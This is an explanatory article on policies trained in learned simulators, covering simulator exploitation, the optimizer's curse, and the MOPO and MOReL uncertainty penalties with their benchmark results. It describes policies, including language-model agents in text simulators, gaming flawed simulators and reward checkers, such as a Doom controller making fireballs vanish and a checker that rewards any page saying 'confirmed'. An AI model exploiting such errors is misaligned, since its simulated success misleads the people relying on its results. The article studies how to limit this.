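# Pessimism, uncertainty penalties and real-data correction for policies trained in learned simulators

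## What is a learned simulator, and why do policies exploit it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Real-world trials are often expensive. A robot wears out its joints, and a program that practises on a live website may place real orders. Since around 1990, researchers have let programs practise in a learned simulator, which is a model trained on records of the real thing to predict what follows each action. The simulator is cheap and fast, but it is always somewhat wrong, and a program that practises in it for long enough tends to learn behaviour that relies on its errors. Engineers in simulated control and robotics have developed several ways to limit this problem, which now also affects language models that act on web pages, apps and terminals.

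### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step, the *policy*, which is the rule for choosing actions, picks an action based on the environment's current state. The environment then moves to a next state and returns a number called the reward. For a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, the state might include the joint angles and the cup's position, the action might be the motor torques for the next fraction of a second, and the reward might measure how much closer the cup has moved to the shelf. One pass through the loop is a transition, and a sequence of transitions is a *rollout*.

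The *return* of a rollout is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9 the weights sum to 10, so the effective planning horizon is about ten steps. The value of a policy is its average return over many rollouts, and training searches for a policy with a high value.

In online learning, the policy acts in the *real environment* while it learns and gets immediate feedback when an action turns out badly. In offline learning, it cannot try actions and has only *logged data*, which are transitions that another policy recorded earlier. That other policy is usually the one already in service, as He (2023) notes in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

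A *learned simulator*, also called a world model or dynamics model, is trained on the same records. For each logged transition, the model learns to predict the next state, and often the reward, from the state and action. Once it predicts well, a policy can train without the real environment, on rollouts in which the model generates every next state.

A language model can also serve as a learned simulator. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a text world model as one that takes a state and a candidate action and predicts the resulting web page, terminal output, tool response or user reply. If an agent types a command to delete a file, for example, the model predicts what the terminal would print. They point out that, unlike in robot simulators, correctness in text depends on meaning, and there is rarely a single right next state to compare a prediction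 with.

### A game that the policy learned to cheat

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned simulator for a scenario in the shooter game Doom where the player dodges fireballs from monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of a policy that moved at random and used them to train a network to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die in it. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the network's predictions.

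In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither tactic works in the real game. This is *simulator exploitation*, in which a policy gets high simulated reward by relying on the simulator's errors.

Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called temperature to control how random the simulator's predictions were. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then scored them in the real game.

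| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random movement scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. The result at temperature 0.10 reflects a broken simulator more than the policy's skill at exploiting it, since at that setting the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Higher temperatures helped, probably because a trick that relies on one precise flaw fails when the flaw appears only some of the time. At 1.30 the simulated game was too hard to learn from well. Choosing by simulated score alone would have selected the worst of the five settings.

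### Why search finds errors

A policy can exploit a simulator's errors even if the simulator does not systematically overestimate value. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0, and the simulator predicts each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy takes the action with the highest prediction, which is about 1.54 on average, although the action's true value is 0.

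With a hundred actions, the expected best prediction is about 2.5. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected range of a hundred normal draws as 5.015, and the expected maximum is half of that because the distribution is symmetric. Cook's approximation for large samples gives about 3.2 for a thousand actions. The gap keeps growing with more search, but more and more slowly.

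Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. To prove it, let A be the action with the highest prediction and B the action that is truly best. A's prediction is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Which action is B does not depend on the predictions, so B's overestimate averages zero, and A's must average zero or more.

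In real problems, correlated errors and differences between the options' true values both shrink the gap. If the simulator overrates all actions by the same amount, their ranking stays right and picking the best adds no further bias. Neighbouring actions usually share much of their error, so the errors of a million options are not a million independent draws. To measure the effect of differences in true value, Smith and Winkler considered three options with evenly spaced true values, again with errors of standard deviation 1. According to their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 when the true values are equal to 0.54 at a spacing of 1 and 0.07 at a spacing of 3.

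In the example of ten equal actions, disappointment alone does no harm, because any choice would have earned 0. Noise does harm when it makes a worse action look better than the best one. When the three options are spaced 0.4 apart, the decision maker picks the best one only half the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a similar example. Moving right ends the game with reward 0, while moving left leads to a second state with many actions, each with a random reward that averages −0.1. Left is the worse move, but the learner may choose it because, among so many noisy estimates, at least one nearly always looks positive.

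### Distribution shift

The example of ten actions assumed that every prediction is equally noisy. In a learned simulator, predictions are usually less accurate where there is less training data, which makes the problem a good deal worse because search drifts towards those areas. Suppose that nine of the ten actions are common in the logged data and their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the tenth is rare and its error has a standard deviation of 1. All ten are still worth 0. The rare action now has the highest prediction about 44 per cent of the time, and when it does, that prediction is too high by about 0.9 on average.

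In a task with many steps, the policy's choices also determine which states come next. A policy that differs from the one that produced the logged data will reach states that the log hardly covers, where the simulator must extrapolate. *Distribution shift* is this mismatch between the data a model learned from and the situations it is used in. The Doom simulator, for example, learned from random play, which survives about 210 steps on average, so the log probably held little from late in long games, where a good controller spends its time. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute most of the failures to states far from the training data.

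High accuracy on held-out records does not protect against exploitation, because those records also come from the old policy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a constructed example with one adjustable treatment, in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated and the historical data come from random assignment. Optimising the treatment against that model still produces a predicted gain when the true gain is zero. The optimised treatment lies in a region where data are sparse, so the model's error there barely affects its average error over the historical records. Online learning exposes such a mistake the first time the policy acts on it, but offline, as He observes, there is no exploration to correct the model.

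How badly policies exploit a learned simulator depends on the setting. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns for a method that plans a few steps ahead and replans after every real step. It found only small differences, which it attributed to the short horizon and constant replanning. The comparison covered one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each.

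Better modelling cannot entirely remove the risk of exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some policy above another while the real environment ranks the two the other way round. The paper proves that, for any set of policies rich enough to contain all the small variations on some starting policy, a simulator reverses at least one pair unless it ranks every policy exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. The result holds even among policies that are close to optimal. However, it covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and the reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount. The paper also shows that a small enough model error combined with a short enough horizon rules out reversals of a size that matters.

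### Two kinds of uncertainty

If policies exploit a learned simulator where it has too little data to predict reliably, the natural first step is to identify those regions. The spread of the model's predictions is not enough to identify them, because it can come from randomness in the environment as well as from a lack of data.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the environment itself, which more data would not reduce. After four flips of a fair coin, someone can only guess at the chance of heads. After ten thousand flips, they know it to within about one percentage point, but the next flip is just as unpredictable.

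A policy can exploit a simulator only where the simulator is guessing. If a monster in the game fires at random one time in five and the simulator has learned that rate correctly, a policy that plans around it will do as well in reality as in simulation. Penalising that randomness would teach the policy to avoid risks that the simulator already models correctly. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier work on exploitation relied mainly on estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In practice, this is hard to separate from randomness. If the training data include an action only twice, with different outcomes, there is little evidence to show whether the difference is due to chance or to something the model hasn't learned.

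### Wrong transitions and wrong rewards

A simulator can mispredict what happens next or misjudge how good the result is. Suppose an agent trains on a simulated shop, and a checking program gives a reward when an order goes through. If the simulator shows a confirmation page for an item that the real shop would report as out of stock, the transition is wrong, even though the checker scored the page correctly. If the checker rewards any page that contains the word "confirmed", the reward is wrong, and it would be wrong on the real site too.

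Researchers call the exploitation of a faulty reward *reward hacking*, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues define it by the same reversal of rankings, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. An error in the reward for one state changes the return in proportion to how often the policy visits that state. An error in a transition changes which states follow, so it affects the rewards at every later step. It does no harm when γ is 0, because then only the immediate reward counts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that any case of simulator exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, but some cases of reward hacking can't be restated as simulator exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on the action, and the policies being compared choose actions without regard to the state, errors in predicting the next state can't affect the return.

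A method that measures uncertainty about the next state will not detect a badly written checker. Many simulators predict both the next state and the reward, and can get either wrong. But work such as *RENEW* (2026), on repairing exploitable world models, deals only with transitions. Methods from control and robotics for limiting exploitation also focus mostly on them.

### The main remedies

*Pessimism* assigns lower value to actions whose predicted outcomes have less support in the data, most often through an *uncertainty penalty* that lowers the simulated reward, as in MOPO and MOReL, two offline methods from 2020. *Short rollouts* start the simulator from states observed in the real environment and stop after a few steps, before errors build up. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) uses them. *Behaviour regularisation* keeps the new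 policy close to the behaviour in the logged data, where the simulator's predictions are most reliable. *Correction with real data* runs the policy in the real environment, or in a sandbox (an isolated, resettable copy of real software), and retrains the simulator on the resulting data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends this whenever a policy has begun to exploit its model.

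## How do MOPO and MOReL penalise uncertainty?

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) and *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) are concurrent papers that turned pessimism into practical algorithms for offline learning. Both train several simulators on the same logged data and use them to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. They then train a policy on a simulator altered to make uncertain actions less attractive. *MOPO* subtracts from the simulated reward an amount that grows with the uncertainty, while *MOReL* ends a simulated rollout as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold.

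### How MOPO trains a policy

MOPO adapts an earlier method for online learning, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which has no uncertainty penalty. Training runs as follows.

1. Train an ensemble of seven neural networks on the logged transitions, each one separately. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state and for the reward, which together describe a bell-shaped range of outcomes. Keep the five networks that predict best on 1,000 transitions set aside for the purpose.
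2. Pick a state from the logged data and let the current policy choose an action. Choose one of the five networks at random and draw the next state and reward from its predicted range. Continue for h steps, where h is 1 or 5 in most of the experiments.
3. Replace each simulated reward r(s,a) with a penalised reward, r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a). Here u(s,a) estimates the simulator's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily that estimate counts.
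4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on batches that are 5 per cent logged transitions and 95 per cent simulated ones. Then return to step 2.

The networks never change after step 1, so protection against their mistakes has to come from the penalty and the short rollouts.

### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

MOPO's penalty comes from a proof that a policy's return in the simulator, with penalised rewards, is never higher than its return in the real environment. The proof requires u to be at least as large as the simulator's true error everywhere, and λ to have the right value.

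The proof compares the simulated return with the real return by swapping one transition at a time. Fix a policy, and let Wⱼ be its average return when the simulator produces the first j transitions and the real environment produces all the later ones. W₀ is then the real return, and as j grows, Wⱼ approaches the simulated return. The gap between the two is a sum of small changes:

simulated return − real return = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

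Each bracket contains two rollouts that differ in a single transition. In W₁ − W₀, for example, the simulator makes the first transition in one case and the real environment makes it in the other, and both rollouts then continue in the real environment. The effect of that one swap is

G(s,a) = (average real value of the next state that the simulator predicts) − (average real value of the next state that actually follows),

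where the value of a state is the return that the policy earns from there onwards. Suppose the simulator predicts that a robot stays upright, a position worth 8, when the robot in fact falls over, a position worth 1. Then G is 7. Adding up the swaps, with the usual discounting, gives

simulated return − real return = γ × (discounted sum of G along simulated rollouts).

The states in this sum are the ones the policy reaches inside the simulator, so they can be found without running the policy in the real environment. But G still depends on values in the real environment, which are unknown, so the next step replaces it with an upper bound that does not. If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, every value lies between −c and c, where c = r_max/(1 − γ). If d(s,a) is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state, then |G| ≤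 c × d(s,a).

If u(s,a) is at least d(s,a) for every state and action, it follows that

real return ≥ simulated return − γc × (discounted sum of u along simulated rollouts).

Setting λ = γc makes the right-hand side exactly the return with rewards r − λu, which completes the argument.

The bound is very cautious. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then c = 10 and λ = 9. If the simulator puts 5 per cent of the probability on the wrong next state, d is 0.1, because 5 per cent is missing from one state and 5 per cent is surplus in another. The penalty is then 0.9 per step, which nearly cancels the best possible reward of 1. It is this large because the bound covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability moves from the worst possible future to the best one.

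Yu and colleagues then bound the real return of the trained policy. Let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u along the simulated rollouts of a policy π. The trained policy's real return is at least the real return of any other policy π minus 2λε(π). One λε(π) is the penalty subtracted from π's simulated return, and the other allows for the simulator underestimating π's return. ε should be small for the policy that generated the log, because the simulator was trained on that policy's transitions, so MOPO's policy should do at least about as well as the old one. But ε may be large for the best possible policy if the log hardly covers what that policy does, and the guarantee is then weak.

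### What the guarantee assumes

The strongest assumption is that u is at least as large as the error for every state and action, including those absent from the log. Yu and colleagues call such a u admissible and assume in their proof that it is given. Logged data can't confirm that u is admissible, because the log doesn't cover the cases in doubt.

The other assumptions are easier to accept. Rewards must have a known limit, which is usually true. The reward function must be known, or u must also cover errors in the predicted reward. Training must find the policy with the highest penalised return. The bound is on average return, so a policy with a good guarantee can still fail badly in a single episode.

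The implementation also uses the simulator differently from the proof. The proof follows a policy for a whole episode, while the implementation simulates a few steps from a logged state and relies on a learned estimate of the value of the rest of the episode. That estimate has errors that u does not measure.

### MOPO's default penalty is not disagreement

Since nobody can supply an admissible u, Yu and colleagues use a substitute. Each network in the ensemble predicts a variance for every number in the next state. MOPO combines these into one figure per network and takes the largest:

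u(s,a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖,

where Σᵢ is the variance predicted by network i and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. Yu and colleagues state that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", so the proof motivates the method but does not cover the version that they ran.

MOPO's penalty is different from ensemble disagreement, which compares the networks' mean predictions. Suppose all five networks predict that a robot will move 2.0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A disagreement penalty would be zero, but MOPO's penalty would reflect the 0.5. If the predictions instead ranged from 1 to 3 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, disagreement would be large and MOPO's penalty would be small.

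In principle, a network's predicted variance measures randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), while disagreement between the networks in an ensemble reflects a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). Yu and colleagues wanted to capture both, and reasoned that taking the maximum over an ensemble would help. MOPO's default penalty can still penalise an action for randomness that the simulator has learned correctly. How well either quantity tracks the simulator's actual errors has to be tested empirically.

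Later writing often confuses the two. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, define uncertainty as disagreement between mean predictions, subtract it from the reward, and cite MOPO as an example of this design. The confusion is understandable, because the title of the detailed algorithm in the MOPO paper includes the words "ensemble uncertainty", and one of the paper's experiments does use disagreement. The survey by He describes the default correctly.

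### How MOReL stops a rollout

MOReL also starts by training a simulator on logged data. It then builds a modified copy, which Kidambi and colleagues call a pessimistic Markov decision process. A Markov decision process formally specifies a task's states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor.

The modification depends on a detector that labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the predicted and true probabilities of the next state are guaranteed to differ by at most a small amount α, and unknown otherwise. A pair may therefore be labelled unknown even if the simulator's prediction for it is correct.

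For known pairs, the copy behaves like the original simulator. If the policy takes an unknown action, the copy moves to a state called HALT and stays there, with a reward of −κ at every step. With a large κ, a policy that takes an unknown action loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards. Any planning or reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a good policy in the copy, optionally starting from one that imitates the logged behaviour.

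MOReL's theoretical detector, like MOPO's admissible u, is unavailable in practice, so the working version uses ensemble disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and define the disagreement for a state-action pair as the largest distance between any two networks' mean predictions. They set the threshold at the mean disagreement over all pairs in the log plus β standard deviations, and tune β between zero and the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the log. When a simulated step exceeds the threshold, the program ends the rollout and assigns a large negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the log minus an offset of between 30 and 200.

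MOReL rollouts can last 400 or 500 steps, while MOPO's usually last one to five. MOReL uses its detector, rather than a fixed short rollout length, to keep the policy from drifting far from the data.

### What MOReL guarantees

MOReL's guarantee also starts from a comparison between the altered simulator and reality. Set κ to R_max, the largest size that a reward can have. HALT then pays the worst possible reward for ever, so sending a policy there can't make it look better than it really is. The pessimistic copy can overrate a policy only through small errors in the known region, or through a wrong picture of the starting states. If the starting states are right, it overrates any policy by at most

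2γR_max α/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and α = 0.01, this comes to 1.8, while returns range from −10 to 10. MOReL's score is therefore an approximate lower bound on the real return, and the bound tightens as α shrinks.

The pessimistic copy can underrate a policy by more the sooner the policy reaches an unknown pair. If that takes T steps, the copy can underrate the policy by up to 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, on top of the errors above. In the same example, it can underrate a policy that reaches an unknown pair after exactly five steps by up to 11.8, and one that takes fifty steps by only about 0.1. MOReL can therefore find a policy nearly as good as the best one if the best one takes a long time to reach an unknown pair.

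Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better. Their example is a row of states with reward only at the far end. The log contains the right move from the first state, the wrong move from the second, and nothing about the states between there and the end. Any algorithm can only guess which of three actions leads forward from each of those states, so the expected time to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the row.

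### A graded penalty compared with a hard stop

Suppose a simulator predicts a reward of 10 for action A, with u = 4, and a reward of 6 for action B, with u = 0.5. To compare the two methods, assume u is both MOPO's penalty and MOReL's disagreement.

| Rule | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 6 | A |
| MOPO, λ = 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | A |
| MOPO, λ = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | B |
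| MOReL, threshold 3 | unknown, leads to HALT | 6 | B |

Under MOPO, the better choice switches from A to B when λ rises above about 1.14. MOReL treats A as unknown because its u exceeds the threshold of 3. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 10, taking A would earn 10 once and −10 at every later step, for a discounted total of −80, while B earns 6 if no further reward follows it.

A large enough predicted reward can always outweigh MOPO's penalty. If the simulator predicted a reward of 20 for A, MOPO at λ = 2 would prefer A to B by 12 to 5, whereas MOReL would still exclude A. MOPO can therefore favour an action whose reward the simulator greatly overestimates, while MOReL excludes that action if its uncertainty estimate exceeds the threshold. Below the threshold, MOReL applies no penalty, so an action C with a predicted reward of 6.4 and u = 2.9 would beat B, although MOPO at λ = 1 scores C at only 3.5.

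The right choice depends on how reliable u is. If the true reward never differs from the prediction by more than u, A is worth at least 6 and B at least 5.5, so A has the better worst case, and both MOReL and MOPO at λ = 2 avoid it unnecessarily. If the error can be twice as large as u, A may be worth only 2 while B is worth at least 5, so B is safer. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a parameter to tune, higher when u underestimates the error and lower when u overestimates it.

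Yu and colleagues see an advantage in a graded penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions on its way back to familiar states without ending the rollout. Kidambi and colleagues report that hard stops make the simulated reward uneven, so training can become slow or noisy if the threshold is too strict.

### What MOPO achieved in 2020

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a public collection of logged datasets for offline learning. They used three simulated bodies that must move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a flat, two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. The MuJoCo physics engine served as the real environment, and no physical robot was involved.

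Each body came with four datasets. "Random" came from an untrained policy and "medium" from a partly trained one. "Mixed", which other papers call "medium-replay", contains all the data a policy collected during training. "Medium-expert" combines data from a fully trained policy and a weaker one. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

MOPO averaged about 37 over the twelve datasets. MBPO, the same approach without a penalty, averaged about 24, and copying the logged actions averaged about 25. BRAC-v, the better of the two competing methods that keep the policy close to logged behaviour, averaged about 30. MOPO beat MBPO on eleven datasets and had the highest score of all the methods on six. It did best on the mixed data, where it won all three comparisons, and badly on the medium data, where it won none. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in a log from a single policy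 vary too little for a simulator to generalise from them.

The worst case was the hopper with medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0 without a penalty, and copying the logged actions scored 111.9. The penalty did not help the policy recover good behaviour that was already in the log.

For most datasets, Yu and colleagues tried four combinations of rollout length and λ and reported the one with the best final score. Someone with only logged data could not choose settings this way, because the score comes from running the policy in the real environment. The published scores therefore show how well MOPO can perform with well-chosen settings.

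The stronger evidence for the penalty comes from two tasks that the logged policies had never attempted. In the first, the log showed a half-cheetah running, and the new reward was for running while jumping as high as possible. The best logged episode scored 1,809 on this task, and MOPO scored 4,017. In the second, the log showed a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle. The best logged episode scored 2,312 and MOPO scored 2,531, but BRAC-v also beat the best logged episode, with 2,333.

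The gain faded as the task moved further from the data, because a penalty cannot supply information about movements missing from the log. At 45 degrees MOPO scored 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best logged episode, and at 60 and 90 degrees it failed.

### Which penalty mattered

Yu and colleagues also tested different penalties while keeping the rest of MOPO the same. They compared the default penalty with ensemble disagreement, no penalty, and the simulator's true error, which they could compute in some tasks because the real environment was itself a program. The table gives average returns ± standard deviations.

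| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | Half-cheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (default) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

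On the half-cheetah's mixed data, removing the penalty changed the average by only 3 points, though the results became more erratic. On the ant task, removing it eliminated nearly all of the return. The penalty mattered most where the policy had to leave the logged behaviour, as expected if it works by stopping the policy from exploiting the simulator in poorly covered states.

The result for the jumping task is not clear-cut. MOPO without a penalty averaged −981, but its standard deviation was 5,625, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. MBPO, which also has no penalty, scored 2,971.

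Predicted variance and disagreement performed about equally on the D4RL data, and variance did better on the two new tasks. Averaging the predicted variances over the ensemble instead of taking the largest made almost no difference on the jumping task. The true-error penalty was expected to perform best, but it did 9 per cent better than the default on one task and 5 per cent worse on the other. Yu and colleagues interpret the small gap as evidence that their estimate was good enough. Two tasks are weak evidence for this, and a perfect error measure would not necessarily give the best results with the rest of the method unchanged.

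### What MOReL achieved in 2020

Kidambi and colleagues first tested MOReL on four simulated bodies, the three above and the ant, with five logged datasets for each. Each dataset contained a million steps recorded by a partly trained policy, and the five differed in the random noise added. MOReL had the highest average in 12 of the 20 cases, and a version of BRAC, the strongest competitor, led in 5. On the ant data without added noise, MOReL scored 3,663, compared with 2,839 for the best earlier method and 1,241 for the policy that recorded the data. MOReL lost all five half-cheetah comparisons, though by modest margins.

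MOReL scored much lower when the log came from an untrained policy. Its score on the ant fell from 3,663 to 1,001, and its scores on the other three bodies fell by between a third and two thirds.

Kidambi and colleagues then ran MOReL on the twelve D4RL datasets and took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. The table shows averages over the three bodies. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses no simulator and lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log.

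| Dataset type | MOReL | MOPO | CQL | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.8 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| Medium | 71.8 | 29.4 | 68.5 | 52.8 |
| Medium-replay | 61.2 | 53.2 | 42.5 | 16.4 |
| Medium-expert | 85.9 | 43.9 | 90.7 | 41.4 |
| All twelve | 64.4 | 36.6 | 54.9 | 31.4 |

This does not show that a hard stop is better than a graded penalty. MOPO and MOReL also differ in their uncertainty estimates, rollout lengths and policy-training algorithms, and nobody varied these one at a time. MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets, and MOReL scored higher on the other eight. Kidambi and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, used runs in the real environment to help set their method's options.

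Kidambi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the threshold. They trained hopper policies with thresholds set to different multiples of the largest disagreement in the log, and compared the return inside the pessimistic simulator with the real return.

| Disagreement allowed | Return in the simulator | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × largest in log | 1,315 | 2,082 |
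| 0.2 × | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 × | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 × | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No limit | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With a limit at or below the largest logged disagreement, the simulated return stayed below the real one, as it should in theory. With a looser limit or none, the simulated return was too high, and the policy with the best simulated return ranked fifth of six in reality. Too strict a limit also hurt performance considerably, because the policy could not use large parts of the data. Rewards in this task are mostly positive, so ending the rollout was enough of a penalty without an extra negative reward. In a task where every step has a negative reward, a policy might learn to end the rollout early unless the penalty κ is large.

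### How far to trust the benchmark scores

A pessimistic method can score well on these benchmarks without learning much from the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline methods on data whose rewards they had set to zero, replaced with random numbers or reversed in sign. The policies often scored well on the true reward, and some beat policies trained with it.

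Pessimism and the way people collect data together explain this. Pessimism pushes a policy to stay for as long as possible where the log has data. In the hopper task, a fall ends the episode, so long logged episodes come from hoppers that stayed upright. A policy that stays inside the data therefore tends to stay upright too. The experiments did not include MOPO or MOReL, but the proof that pessimism pushes a policy to stay inside the data covers both.

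Part of MOPO's and MOReL's D4RL scores may therefore come from the data rather than from optimising reward. This objection applies much less to MOPO's jumping task, because the logged policies had not been trained to jump and MOPO more than doubled the best logged return.

### How later methods compare

Later methods score well above both. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026), which uses no simulator, averages 95.5 on D4RL's movement tasks. This is not directly comparable with the 2020 scores of 64.4 and 36.6, because the benchmark's datasets have since changed and papers include different ones.

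Some newer methods, including COMBO, RAMBO and the more recent ROMI, keep the simulator but do not estimate its uncertainty. ROMI, introduced by Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, instead trains the simulator to make cautious predictions. They report that it matches or beats MOBILE, a 2023 method that estimates uncertainty, on datasets from the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks.

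Ni and colleagues drop the penalty because they argue that pessimism can lock a policy into mediocre behaviour. In their example, a policy chooses between two options, but the log contains only the first, which gives a reward half the time. The ensemble disagrees about ten times as much about the untried option, so with a big enough λ the policy always picks the first, even if the second would give a reward every time. Their method, NEUBAY, trains the policy across all the simulators in the ensemble and lets it briefly try the unfamiliar option when deployed. The policy loses a little reward if that option is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

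Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performs about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it gets the best result on seven. Its advantage is greatest on data collected by poor policies. It still uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to end a simulated rollout, but it doesn't add MOReL's penalty for ending there.

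## Does ensemble disagreement show where a model is wrong?

MOPO's penalty and MOReL's hard stop protect a policy only if the uncertainty estimate rises where the learned simulator is wrong. Logged data can't confirm this, so researchers check it in tasks where a physics engine can supply the true next state. In simulated locomotion, ensemble estimates rank errors fairly well, but they miss errors that all the networks share. Their scale also varies so much between tasks that the size of the penalty needs careful tuning.

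### The common estimates

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the estimates that researchers had been using in place of the true error. All of them start from an ensemble like MOPO's, in which network i predicts a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. MOPO's default is the largest predicted variance, and MOReL's estimate is the largest pairwise difference between means. The others are these:

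- Ensemble standard deviation is the spread of all the networks' predictions pooled together. Its square, the ensemble variance, is the average of the σᵢ² plus the variance of the μᵢ.
- Log-likelihood variance draws a next state from one network, computes the log of the probability density that each network gives to that state, and takes the variance of the results.
- Leave-one-out divergence measures how far one randomly chosen network's predicted distribution lies from the pooled prediction of the others.

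The ensemble standard deviation depends on how much the networks disagree and on the spread each one predicts. If five networks predict that a robot will move 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble standard deviation is about 0.71 metres, almost all of it from disagreement. If all five predict 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ensemble standard deviation is 0.5 metres, all of it from the predicted spread.

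### How well the estimates track error

Lu and colleagues ran two tests with small networks on the half-cheetah and the hopper. In the first, they trained the ensemble on one D4RL dataset and measured its errors on data from other policies controlling the same body. The second test was closer to simulator exploitation. They trained policies in the simulator without a penalty and kept the five whose simulated return most exceeded their real return. They then replayed each simulated step in the physics engine to find the true next state.

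The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the true squared error. A value of 1 means the estimate puts the errors in the right order, and 0 means it has no relation to them.

| Estimate | Half-cheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
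| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The top three estimates perform similarly, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead. The last two are nearly useless on the half-cheetah. Lu and colleagues think likelihoods are too sensitive to small flaws in the predicted distributions, and note that leave-one-out divergence came from online learning, which has much less data.

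On the half-cheetah, all three of the better estimates did worse on the exploiting policies, the ones a penalty has to stop. The test may also overstate how well the estimates work, because the policies had trained without a penalty. Training against a penalty favours errors that the penalty misses, for the same reason that picking the highest of many noisy predictions favours overestimates.

Predicted variance does almost as well as disagreement, although in principle it measures randomness. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) point out in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that these physics tasks are deterministic, so all of the error comes from the model. When a network predicts a wide range of outcomes, the spread therefore reflects the model's own shortcomings. These experiments don't show how well predicted variance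 would work in an environment with real randomness.

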